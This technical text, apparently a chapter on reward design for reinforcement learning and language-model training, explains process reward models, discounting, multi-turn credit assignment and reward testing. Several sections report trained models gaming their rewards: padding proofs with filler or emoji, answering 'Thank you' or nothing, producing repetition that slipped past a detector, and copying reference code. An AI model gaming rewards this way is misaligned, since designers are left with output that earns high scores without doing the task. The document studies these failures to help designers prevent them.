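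Learning such a policy takes about K times as many samples as ordinary reinforcement learning, where K is the number of attempts, because repeated attempts magnify small probabilities. With 100 independent attempts, an action that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and one that succeeds 2 per cent of the time has an 87 per cent chance. To choose between them, the agent has to measure a difference of one percentage point.

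## Step scores, length and turns in language-model training

A language model in training usually gets one reward, at the end of an answer that may run to thousands of tokens. That reward gives little indication of where the reasoning went wrong, so designers have also tried scoring each step. They then have to decide how to combine the scores. An ordinary sum is a poor choice because a model can raise it by writing more steps.

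### Scoring answers and scoring steps

The simplest reward comes from a program that gives 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. An outcome reward model is instead trained to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of the reasoning, typically a line or a short paragraph.

Training a PRM requires a label for every step. People can provide the labels, as they did for the PRM800K data set, but this is expensive. A cheaper method has a second model finish the solution several times from each step. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used eight continuations and labelled a step correct if at least one reached the right answer. Such a label shows that the problem is still solvable, but not that the step helped. If each continuation has a 30 per cent chance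 of success, at least one of the eight succeeds 94 per cent of the time. A step that only repeats the previous one leaves this chance unchanged, so it will usually get the same label as a useful step.

PRMs work well for choosing among finished answers. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) took 1,024 answers from another model for each problem in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and kept the one their PRM rated highest. Accuracy was 62.6 per cent, compared with 42.4 per cent for a single answer and 57.4 per cent for a majority vote. Mismatches between a solution's score and its quality matter more in training, because training changes the model to produce higher-scoring answers, while choosing among finished answers leaves the model unchanged.

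### Why a sum favours extra steps

A process reward model (PRM) scores the solution so far, so its score is a level. Adding up the scores therefore rewards the level at every step. If all scores are positive, every extra step raises the total, much as a survival bonus does.

Suppose a solution has four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2, where the last score is low because that step contains an error. The scores add up to 2.8. Adding ten filler steps at 0.9 each raises the sum to 11.8, although the error remains and the lowest score is still 0.2. The filler also raises the average, from 0.70 to 0.84, so dividing by the number of steps does not solve the problem. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a sum lets a few high-scoring steps compensate for incorrect ones.

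Gao and colleagues showed this by training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with PPO. A correct final answer earned 5 points, and each step could earn up to 1 more. The table gives the percentage of MATH test problems solved, first when the model always chose its most probable next token and then when it sampled tokens at random.

| Reward in training | Most probable token | Random sampling |
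|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Correct answer only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Plus outcome reward model | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| Plus summed step scores | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Plus clipped step scores | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Plus differences in step scores | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Plus clipping and differences | 31.44 | 28.20 |

The result for summed step scores comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because accuracy fell sharply after that. The other trained models completed all five. The outcome reward model made almost no difference, probably because it only estimated what the answer check already measured exactly.

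With summed scores, the model wrote more and more short steps, until some consisted of a single word or an emoji. One such answer had a return of 146.42. The PRM scored some of the meaningless steps at only 0.12 to 0.20, but adding a step that scores 0.12 still gives a higher return than stopping. A better PRM would reduce the incentive to add steps, but would not remove it unless useless steps scored zero or less.

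### Clipping and differences

Gao and colleagues tested two remedies. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

min(s_k − η, 0)

Here s_k is the score of step k. With a threshold of 0.8, the four scores in the example become 0, 0, 0 and −0.6, and filler steps that score 0.9 earn nothing. But because no step can earn a positive reward, a model can also avoid penalties by writing fewer steps. The reward for a correct answer has to be large enough to outweigh that incentive.

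The second remedy, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. In a solution with K steps, the rewards are

s_k − s_{k+1} for every step before K−1

s_{K−1} for step K−1

0 for the last step

The last step needs no score of its own because the answer check follows immediately. Let C be the reward for the final answer. Without discounting, the return from any step k before the last is

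(s_k − s_{k+1}) + (s_{k+1} − s_{k+2}) + … + s_{K−1} + C = s_k + C

The return from the first step is s_1 + C, however long the solution is, so filler cannot raise it without limit.

Delta looks like an incremental reward, but it subtracts in the opposite direction. If each step instead earns the gain since the previous step, s_k − s_{k−1}, with s_0 = 0, the return from step k is

(s_k − s_{k−1}) + (s_{k+1} − s_k) + … + (s_K − s_{K−1}) + C = s_K − s_{k−1} + C

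The score s_{k−1} is already fixed when the model begins step k, so step k can affect only the last score and the answer. Rewarding gains is therefore equivalent to giving the PRM's last score as a single reward at the end. Delta credits each step with its own score, not later ones. The returns in the four-step example, leaving out C, are as follows:

| Return from | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
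|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed scores | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Gains | 0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.7 |

Delta gives each step the same credit as summing step scores with a discount factor of 0 and adding an undiscounted reward for the answer. This works because policy-gradient updates credit a step only with rewards from that step onward. A high score at step 2 raises the reward of step 2 and lowers the reward of step 1 by the same amount, but the update for step 2 leaves out step 1's reward, which would otherwise cancel out the score.

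Both kinds of difference can still reward filler. With gains, a closing sentence scored at 0.9 raises the total from 0.2 to 0.9, unless the PRM's score stays low after an error. With Delta, the last step earns nothing from the PRM, so adding another step at 0.9 looks 0.9 points better than finishing. Clipping the scores first removes this advantage because no clipped score is above zero. This may be why the combination had the highest accuracy in the first column, although the gap is small and the figures have no measure of spread.

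Gao and colleagues also trained five other models, with up to 7 billion parameters, using clipping and differences together. Compared with rewarding only correct answers, this changed accuracy across all six models by −0.42 to +0.86 points when the models always chose the most probable token, and by +0.41 to +1.84 points with random sampling. The two methods prevented the collapse, but the step scores then improved accuracy little beyond what a reliable check of the answer achieved.

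### Scoring a solution by its weakest step

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with a minimum. Researchers already used the lowest step score to choose among finished answers, and one wrong step can ruin a proof. If w is the position of the lowest-scoring step in an n-step solution, the return from step t in their method, PURE, is

G_t = min(s_t, …, s_n) if t ≤ w

G_t = 0 if t > w

In the example, all four steps get a return of 0.2. If the model's other solutions to the same problem have higher minimums, the update makes all four steps less likely. Steps after the weakest one get a return of zero because they can't change the minimum. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of methods for assigning credit, gives a simpler formula that doesn't set these later returns to zero. Under that formula, if three steps scored 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, the last would get a return of 0.9, which would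 reward high-scoring text written after a mistake.

PURE obtains this return without changing the training algorithm. It multiplies each step score by a weight that is larger for low scores, and then adds up the results as usual:

s_k* = s_k · e^(−s_k/T) / (e^(−s_1/T) + … + e^(−s_n/T))

As the temperature T approaches zero, the weakest step's weight approaches 1 and the others approach 0. At T = 0.1, which Cheng and colleagues used, the weighted scores in the example add up to 0.203. Adding ten filler steps that each score 0.9 raises the total only to 0.209.

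One comparison of the sum and the minimum used a process reward model (PRM) that could give wrong steps negative scores. One answer had three steps of general thinking followed by six solution steps, some of them wrong. With the sum, the first thinking step had a return of 2.54, while most of the solution steps had negative returns. Updating the model on these returns teaches it to discuss a problem without solving it. With the weighted scores used for the minimum, every step had a negative return, and the first wrong step had the lowest.

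Cheng and colleagues tested three models with three rewards. The combined reward used the answer check on only about 800 of some 8,000 training problems. Summing the step scores caused a collapse at training step 25. By training step 80, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics tests was about 30 per cent, down from 39.5 per cent before training. Using the minimum step score instead kept training stable for over 200 steps.

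| Average accuracy | Before training | Answer check only | PRM only | PRM and some answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The best average, 53.3, depends heavily on one test, AMC23, where the combined reward scored 82.5 and the PRM alone and the answer check alone each scored 60. Without that test, the averages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B are 46.0 for the combined reward, 45.4 for the PRM alone and 45.3 for the answer check alone. For the other two models, the combined reward still leads by about 2.5 points without AMC23. All these figures come from the best saved version of each model. On one test, models trained with the PRM also needed only about 30 per cent as many training steps to match the accuracy of models trained with the answer check alone.

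Taking the minimum of the step scores favors fewer steps, the opposite of a sum, because an extra step can lower a minimum but never raise it. Every model trained with the process reward model (PRM) alone eventually exploited this. In one run, from about step 270, the PRM's scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The models had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. A PRM scores each step without seeing what comes after it, so it gives a harmless opening a high score even when no solution follows. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent this.

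Cheng and colleagues describe two further failures. When the baseline counted steps instead of tokens, solutions with more steps lost more reward, and the model learned to put everything into one step. In another run, they doubled the weight of the PRM's scores while still checking some answers. The model began to produce long, repetitive texts that the check accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving zero reward to texts that a detector flagged as repetitive did not help much, because the model found kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

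How long using the minimum score delays a collapse depends on the PRM. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) used PURE's training method with two other PRMs, one trained with labelled steps and one without. With the supervised PRM, training collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and after several hundred on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. In the earlier work, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had lasted until about step 270. The unsupervised PRM was more robust, but training on Qwen2.5-7B collapsed with both PRMs. These results confirm that training on PRM scores alone is unsafe over a long run, even when the scores aren't summed.

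### Rewarding progress

A different approach changes what the score measures. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) proposes that a step's reward should be the change it makes to the chance of a correct answer. If p_k is that chance after step k, the reward is

p_k − p_{k−1}

Suppose the chance of reaching a correct answer starts at 0.4, rises to 0.55 after a useful step, stays there during a filler step and drops to 0.2 after a mistake. If each step's reward is the change in that chance, the rewards are 0.15, 0 and −0.35. Further filler also earns zero because it leaves the chance at 0.2. A process reward model (PRM) that only judges whether each step is correct could give every filler step a high score.

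The chance of success depends on which policy finishes the solution. *Rewarding Progress* argues that this policy, which it calls the prover, should be different from the model in training. The change in the model's own chance of success is the advantage that ordinary training already tries to estimate, so it adds little information. But a prover that solves 99 per cent of problems from any starting point hardly distinguishes good steps from bad ones, and neither does one that nearly always fails.

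These rewards are potential-based shaping rewards, with the prover's chance of success as the potential. That chance is 1 or 0 once the solution is complete, so the rewards for a whole solution telescope to the result of the answer check minus p_0. If the algorithm credits step k with its own reward and all later ones, the total is the final result minus p_{k−1}. Because p_{k−1} is fixed before the step begins, subtracting it can reduce noise but adds no information about which solutions are good. An algorithm can give the change more influence by crediting each step with only the final result plus its own change, which resembles the credit from Delta, but then the best policy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

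Estimating progress directly takes a lot of computation. When the chance of success is near one half, an estimate from eight continuations has a standard error of about 0.18, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.25. This is too imprecise to detect a single step that improves the chance by 0.05. *Rewarding Progress* therefore trains a model to predict progress, because a model can average over many examples. When these predictions guided a search for answers, accuracy was more than 8 per cent higher than with outcome reward models, and the search used computing power 1.5 to 5 times as efficiently. As with other PRMs, success in a search is weaker evidence than success in training, where the model being trained can learn to exploit errors in the predictions.

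### Discounting tokens

When the only reward comes at the end, a discount factor γ lets the designer control answer length. According to Yang and colleagues, nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ to 1, so a correct answer earns the same reward after 500 tokens as after 5,000. With γ below 1, a correct answer of n tokens earns a reward of γ^n, so shorter correct answers earn more.

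Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, show how this balances accuracy against length. Let ε = 1 − γ. If ε is small, γ^n is approximately 1 − εn. With an accuracy of p and an average length of L tokens for correct answers, the expected reward is then approximately

p (1 − εL)

As γ approaches 1, accuracy takes priority, and length only decides between equally accurate policies. In a finite set of policies, a Blackwell-optimal one therefore has the highest accuracy and, among the most accurate, the shortest correct answers. How close γ must be to 1 depends on the other policies in the set. Ayoub and colleagues conclude that a model can shorten its answers up to a point without losing accuracy.

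Suppose one policy is right 80 per cent of the time and always uses 1,000 tokens, while another is right 78 per cent of the time and uses 500. Their returns are equal when

0.80 γ^1000 = 0.78 γ^500

so γ^500 = 0.975 and γ ≈ 0.99995. Below this value, the shorter policy has the higher return. The effective horizon at the crossing point is almost 20,000 tokens, about 20 times the length of the longer answers. At γ = 0.999, which sounds close to 1, the 500-token policy would have the higher return with any accuracy above 49 per cent.

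Ayoub and colleagues describe discounting as equivalent to a small penalty per token, but the two treat wrong answers differently. A wrong answer gets zero reward under discounting, whatever its length. A per-token penalty lowers the reward more for long wrong answers than for short ones, so a model gets more reward by stopping early on problems it is unlikely to solve. The penalty is the more direct choice if the designer also wants to save computing time on failures.

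The experiments multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of tokens in the reasoning section only. Discounting the whole response lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by about 0.5 to 1 point, because the model sometimes omitted required formatting or zeros at the end of long numbers. The experiments also used a penalty to keep the model close to a recent version of itself, since a model that changes too quickly under discounting can learn to stop early and forget how to reason.

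The training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. An answer's advantage is

(its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

GRPO therefore needs no learned value function. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also changes the effect of discounting. If a group consists of two correct answers of 400 and 600 tokens, their rewards at γ = 0.9999 are 0.961 and 0.942. Normalization turns this small difference into advantages of +1 and −1, and the advantages would be the same at γ = 0.99999. Moving γ closer to 1 therefore hardly weakens the pressure to be brief when every answer in a group is correct, but it does weaken it when the group contains both right and wrong answers.

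The table shows the results for two models, averaged over three training runs and ten evaluations of each.

| Test and model | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 91.06 | 91.07 | 218 | 170 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 80.87 | 81.07 | 125 | 109 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.80 | 64.55 | 491 | 385 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 24.48 | 24.75 | 328 | 258 |

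Answers became 13 to 22 per cent shorter with almost no change in accuracy. Ayoub and colleagues chose the discount factor γ that gave the shortest answers without lowering training accuracy, so the table shows results for a well-tuned γ. In a sweep with another model, lower values of γ shortened answers further but could reduce accuracy.

They also trained two models with about 14 billion parameters, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-14B, and evaluated each on four harder tests. Answers were 33 to 43 per cent shorter for Phi-4 and 14 to 22 per cent shorter for Qwen2.5-14B. Accuracy rose in six of the eight comparisons and fell by at most 1.24 points in the other two. Some of the gains were large, such as Phi-4's rise from 51 to 61 per cent on one test. However, each figure is an average over only five evaluations of a trained model.

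### Tasks with several turns

An agent that plays a game or debugs a program writes many responses and gets feedback after each one. The designer can then discount by turn instead of by token. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), which presents a library of environments for language-model agents, distinguishes three ways to define an action: as a single token, a whole response or the entire interaction.

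GRPO is easiest to use when the entire interaction is treated as one action. The algorithm then adds up the rewards from all turns and gives every turn the same advantage, so a useless turn in a successful interaction gets as much credit as the decisive one. To compare alternative responses at each turn, it would have to branch at every turn, and eight responses at each of five turns would produce 8⁵, or 32,768, interactions.

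Liu and colleagues instead treat each response as an action. They calculate the discounted return from every turn, then subtract the mean of all returns in the batch and divide by their standard deviation. Turns can then have different advantages without branching or a learned value function. In their comparisons, GRPO did reasonably well on single-turn tasks but worse on number guessing and Sudoku, which give rewards before the final turn. PPO, which learns a value function, did best on the harder Sudoku task but poorly on Minesweeper.

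They used the guessing game to test the discount factor. The agent, based on the small model Qwen3-1.7B, had to find a number between 1 and 50 and was told after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. If the only reward is 1 point for finding the number, an undiscounted agent, like the robot in the maze, gains nothing by finishing sooner. At γ = 0.9, the point is worth 0.66 on the fifth turn and 0.23 on the fifteenth. In training, lower values of γ led to fewer turns and moved the agent towards binary search, which halves the remaining range with each guess.

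Liu and colleagues give the best possible average as log₂ 50, or about 5.6 turns. If the game ends with a correct guess, the best average is lower, at 243/50 = 4.86 turns. Binary search finds one number on the first guess, two on the second, four on the third, eight on the fourth, 16 on the fifth and the remaining 19 on the sixth. An agent that averages 5.6 turns can therefore still improve.

They also argue that GRPO is incompatible with the incentive to finish early, because treating the interaction as one action effectively fixes γ at 1. This is too strong, since a designer can multiply the final reward by γ once for every turn before GRPO compares the interactions, as Ayoub and colleagues did for tokens. This rewards early success but still gives every turn of an interaction the same credit.

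### Summing or taking the best turn

In some tasks, the agent produces a complete result at every turn and only the best one counts. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The model writes a kernel, receives feedback on whether it works and how fast it runs, and revises it. An incorrect kernel scores 0. A correct one scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard PyTorch implementation, so a kernel that runs twice as fast scores 2.3.

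They first tried giving each turn only its own score, but this gave no credit to a failed first draft that led to a fast kernel. Giving every turn the best score in the sequence ignored what each turn contributed. They therefore compared two returns that look ahead from turn t:

Sum: r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Maximum: the largest of r_t, γ r_{t+1}, γ² r_{t+2}, …

If the first kernel fails, the second matches the standard speed and the third is twice as fast, their scores are 0, 1.3 and 2.3.

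| Return from | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, γ = 0.4 | 0.89 | 2.22 | 2.30 |
| Sum, γ = 0.8 | 2.51 | 3.14 | 2.30 |
| Maximum, γ = 0.4 | 0.52 | 1.30 | 2.30 |
| Maximum, γ = 0.8 | 1.47 | 1.84 | 2.30 |

Summing the scores with γ = 0.8 gives the failed draft a higher return than the best kernel, only because more turns follow it. This matters because Baronio and colleagues compare the returns from all turns of all sequences for the same task. A low γ limits the advantage of early turns, and taking the maximum instead of the sum prevents several decent kernels from counting for more than one excellent one.

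In an evaluation of the trained models over eight turns, the sum with γ = 0.4 started with lower scores on the first turn but improved most with additional turns. The maximum with γ = 0.8 did better with fewer turns. The sum rewards a model for keeping its kernels correct while it revises them, and at γ = 0.4 it gives little weight to anything beyond the next turn or two. This may explain why it improved most even though the evaluation counts only the fastest correct kernel in each sequence, which is a maximum. The comparison covers only two discount factors, and limited computing power prevented more extensive tests, so it does not show that sums are better in general.

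The final model was trained with four turns, summed rewards and γ = 0.4, then tested on 100 new tasks with 16 sequences of eight turns each. The next table shows the best result for each task, with a speed of zero for tasks without a correct kernel.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average relative speed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56% | 0.53 |
| Trained on single turns | 82% | 0.85 |
| Trained on several turns | 82% | 1.10 |

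Training on several turns with the multi-turn reward made the kernels faster only when the model could revise its work, and it did not increase the number of tasks solved. When both models spent the same budget of 128 kernels on independent first attempts, the model trained on single turns wrote slightly faster kernels, at 0.70 against 0.65.

Rewarding intermediate goals worked less well. When Baronio and colleagues gave points for code that merely compiled or ran, the model produced kernels that compiled but gave wrong results. In early experiments, some smaller models also earned points by copying the PyTorch implementation. GRPO amplifies such tricks when no other attempt earns a reward. If one of 16 attempts earns a positive reward and the rest earn zero, that attempt's advantage is about 3.9, however small the reward is.

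### Step rewards for longer tasks

Reports from 2026 describe similar incentives in agents that use tools. *T1* (2026), on agents that work in a computer terminal, uses a reward that counts the tests a program passes. The paper warns that this can encourage an agent to prolong its work just to pass more tests, so that the number of turns grows without control. Unlike filler in a proof, passing another test can be real progress, and an extra turn is a fault only if its drawbacks outweigh its benefit. In the default run with a 122-billion-parameter model, the designers did not adjust the count for length. They divided it by a fixed number instead of the highest count in the batch, so that one extreme result could not change the reward for all the others.

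*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained video-editing agents with GRPO and a process reward model that rewarded behaviours such as inspecting the video and reflecting on the result. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The behaviours had been useful early in training, but the agents came to overuse them. They kept calling tools and gathering evidence, and often ran out of turns before committing to a final edit.

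The researchers responded by reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. Agents trained this way averaged 0.568 on the first three types of task, compared with 0.559 for agents trained on the outcome alone. They also reasoned at greater length and reflected more often than agents trained with a fixed process-reward weight.

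## Testing a reward before and after training

Even experienced practitioners often write rewards whose best policy is not the one they want. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 of them to train an agent in a small gridworld called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate at the previous step, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. After it drinks, it has a 10 per cent chance at each step of becoming thirsty again. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the task metric is the number of steps without hunger.

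The participants, mostly PhD students, had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They could have used the task metric, 1 point for each step without hunger, as the reward, and any of the available algorithms could have learned from it. All but one added rewards to guide the agent.

Booth and colleagues then solved the grid by value iteration, which repeats the Bellman update until the values settle. They did this with each participant's reward and γ, and again with the task metric as the reward. A participant's reward was valid if both policies spent the same time without hunger, wherever the food and water were. Sixteen of the 30 rewards were invalid. Most faults appeared only in the harder layouts. Twenty-five rewards were valid with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 14 with them in opposite corners.

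### Rating states instead of adding rewards

Most participants (83 per cent) set their rewards by judging how good each state was on its own. Only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. This participant set rewards of 1 for neither, 0.3 for hunger alone, −0.35 for thirst alone and −1 for both. The best policy for these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever.

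A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the smaller of the two grids. The agent earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 points walking to the food and 10 points eating for about ten steps, then loses 9 points walking back thirsty. It earns 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, even if thirst never interrupts the outward walk. If it stays at the water, it earns 0.3 per step, or an average of 0.17 if it is thirsty a tenth of the time.

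A judgment of how good a state is is closer to a value than to a reward. Being free of thirst is useful because it lets the agent eat later, and the return already counts those later meals. Adding a separate reward for being free of thirst gives the agent a reason to avoid thirst even if it never eats.

### Rewards that fit one algorithm or one γ

Booth and colleagues also found that 15 of 22 participants (68 per cent) had overfitted their reward to their algorithm or its settings. These 22 had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easiest layout. The researchers retrained agents on every reward each person had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted a final reward as overfitted if an earlier one did better with any of the three by a threshold of 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, or only 4 steps per episode. When they compared averages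 over the three algorithms instead, the share was 46 per cent.

In a larger experiment without participants, the researchers trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards, using different discount factors (γ). For each discount factor, they ranked the rewards by the agents' total time without hunger during training. The rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. One reward gave 0.1 points when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 further runs, agents trained on this reward spent about 47 steps per episode without hunger at γ = 0.8, but about 6 at γ = 0.99.

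These scores cover the whole of training, so a low score can result from slow learning rather than from a reward with the wrong best policy. At γ = 0.99, the values also have a much larger part that is the same for every state, and agents without reward centering learn this part slowly. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one to specify the task and one as a setting that helps the algorithm learn.

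### Ranking trajectories by hand

A designer can find many faults in a reward before training by writing out a few trajectories, each a sequence of states and actions, and calculating their returns. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 22 of 24 practitioners had refined their latest reward by trial and error, but only 2 had scored example trajectories.

Suppose a robot must lift a parcel and carry it to a van that leaves after 200 steps. The departure is part of the task, so it counts as a termination and the robot needs a clock. The draft reward gives 1 point for each lift, 10 for delivery, −5 for falling off the loading dock and −0.1 for every step, with γ = 0.99. The designer writes down five trajectories, from best to worst:

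1. Success: the robot lifts the parcel at the tenth step and delivers it at the twentieth.
2. Slow success: it lifts the parcel at the fortieth step and delivers it at the eightieth.
3. Idling: it stands still until the van leaves.
4. Looping: it lifts the parcel at the tenth step, then puts it down and lifts it again until the van leaves. This is worse than idling because it wears out the gripper.
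5. Quick failure: it falls off the dock at the fifth step.

The return for success is

0.99⁹ × 1 + 0.99¹⁹ × 10 − 0.1 × (1 − 0.99²⁰)/0.01 = 0.91 + 8.26 − 1.82 = 7.35

The same calculation for the other trajectories gives the first column of the table.

| Trajectory | Draft reward | Lifting as a potential | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 7.35 | 6.44 | 8.22 |
| Slow success | −0.33 | −1.00 | 4.49 |
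| Idling | −8.66 | −8.66 | 0 |
| Looping | 30.58 | −8.66 | −1.96 |
| Quick failure | −5.29 | −5.29 | −4.80 |

The draft reward has two faults. Looping has by far the highest return because the robot collects the lifting reward 96 times. Failing quickly also has a higher return than idling, because a fall ends the step penalties. The second fault would not change the best policy, but a half-trained robot that rarely delivers anything could learn to jump off the dock.

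The designer can repair the first fault by replacing the lifting reward with a shaping reward based on a potential, which is 1 while the robot holds the parcel and 0 otherwise. The potential is also set to 0 at the end of every episode, even if the robot is still holding the parcel. The shaping rewards then add up to zero on all five trajectories. The designer can repair the second fault by dropping the step penalty, since discounting already makes a fast delivery worth more than a slow one. Idling and looping would now tie at zero, so a penalty of 0.05 per lift ranks them correctly. The last column matches the designer's ranking.

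### Measuring agreement and risk

With more trajectories, a single number for the agreement between two rankings is convenient. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the trajectory alignment coefficient, which compares the rankings pair by pair:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the designer's. The coefficient lies between −1 and 1. The robot's draft reward orders six pairs correctly and four incorrectly, which gives a coefficient of 0.2. The second version scores 0.53 and the final version scores 1. In a continuing task, potential-based shaping does not change the coefficient as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same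 states.

A reward can rank guaranteed outcomes correctly and still encourage too much risk. In an example from the same paper, a safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that drives safely 90 per cent of the time and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked, although most people would rather leave that car parked. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a test for this problem, in which the designer calculates the probability of success at which acting and doing nothing have the same expected return. For driving, that probability can be converted into the number of kilometres per collision above which driving has a higher expected return than staying parked. The test exposed problems in two published rewards that correctly ranked crashing below idling.

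The repaired robot reward also fails this test. Setting off and idling are equal when

8.22p = 4.80(1 − p)

so p is about 0.37, and the robot would accept a 63 per cent chance of falling off the dock. If the designer will accept at most one fall in 100 attempts, the penalty has to rise from 5 to about 850. A penalty of this size could teach a half-trained robot, which falls often, to stand still.

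In the 2025 paper, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty. When they saw only the rewards, they chose correctly, meaning the reward that trained better agents, 65 per cent of the time. This rose to 93 per cent when they also saw the coefficient. The "expert" ranking used for the coefficient came from the task metric, so it contained none of the mistakes a person might make.

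In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave participants the harder task of tuning the eight weights of the Lunar Lander reward. Five participants saw only the returns of both trajectories in each pair, and six others also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the first group's final rewards landed on the pad 20 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the second group (standard errors of 20 and 18 percentage points). The groups are too small to estimate the benefit precisely, but the first group's poor result suggests that a list of returns is hard to use without a summary. Even with the coefficient, participants changed the weights 44 times on average.

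### Checks during training

Training can uncover behaviour the designer did not think of. The most important check is to plot the task metric beside the return, because the return alone cannot reveal a faulty reward. The designer should also record episode lengths and how often the agent repeats the same states or actions.

A few short experiments help to locate a fault. The designer can retrain with a different γ, a different time limit, or a shorter time step with γ and any per-second rewards adjusted to match. The designer can also solve a small version of the task exactly. For example, each layout of the smaller Hungry Thirsty grid has only 64 states (16 squares times four combinations of hunger and thirst), so value iteration finds the best policy almost at once.

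| Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The return rises while the task metric stalls or falls | The agent collects a reward that does not depend on success, or exploits a measurement error |
| Episodes run to the time limit without success | A survival bonus, a repeatable reward, or a failure penalty that discourages attempts |
| Episodes get shorter without more successes | A step cost that makes quick failure attractive |
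| The agent repeats a few states or actions | A gain it can recreate, or a reward for every extra step |
| A higher γ changes the final policy | A goal beyond the effective horizon |
| A different time limit changes the policy | Code that treats a time-out as a termination, or an agent that needs a clock |
| A shorter time step changes the behaviour | A γ or a per-second reward that the designer did not rescale |
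| The exact solution is right but the trained agent fails | Poor exploration or unsuitable algorithm settings, with a sound reward |

Plots alone are not enough to test a reward. Participants in the Booth study saw live graphs of the task metric, the return and the squares the agent visited, yet more than half submitted an invalid reward. Food and water moved to new corners with each training run, so a participant who trained three or four agents might never have seen a hard layout, whereas the exact check covered all 12 layouts.

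### The boat that never finished the race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The agent's reward was the game's score, which goes up when the player hits targets along the route, not when the player progresses round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

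Suppose the course has 60 targets and takes two minutes to finish. A boat that circles in the lagoon and hits three targets every five seconds hits 72 in that time, 20 per cent more, and it can continue after the other boats have finished. This is the same fault as with the repeated lifts and the circling bicycle. DeepMind (2020) classes it as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. That fits the purpose of the targets, although in OpenAI's account the score was the whole reward, not an addition to a reward for finishing.

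Plotting completed races alongside the score, or mapping the boat's positions, would have revealed the problem early. The designers could fix it by rewarding each target only once, or by rewarding the change in distance along the course, with a deduction for going backwards, so that a full circle in the lagoon adds up to zero. With this second reward, the agent would also need an incentive to finish quickly, such as a discount factor below 1.

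The same fault appeared in the video-editing language-model agents trained in 2026, which overused the behaviours that earned process reward and showed the first two warning signs in the table. The researchers could see it because they recorded the process and outcome rewards separately. In a single combined return, a rise in one could have hidden the fall in the other.

### Faults that the tests can miss

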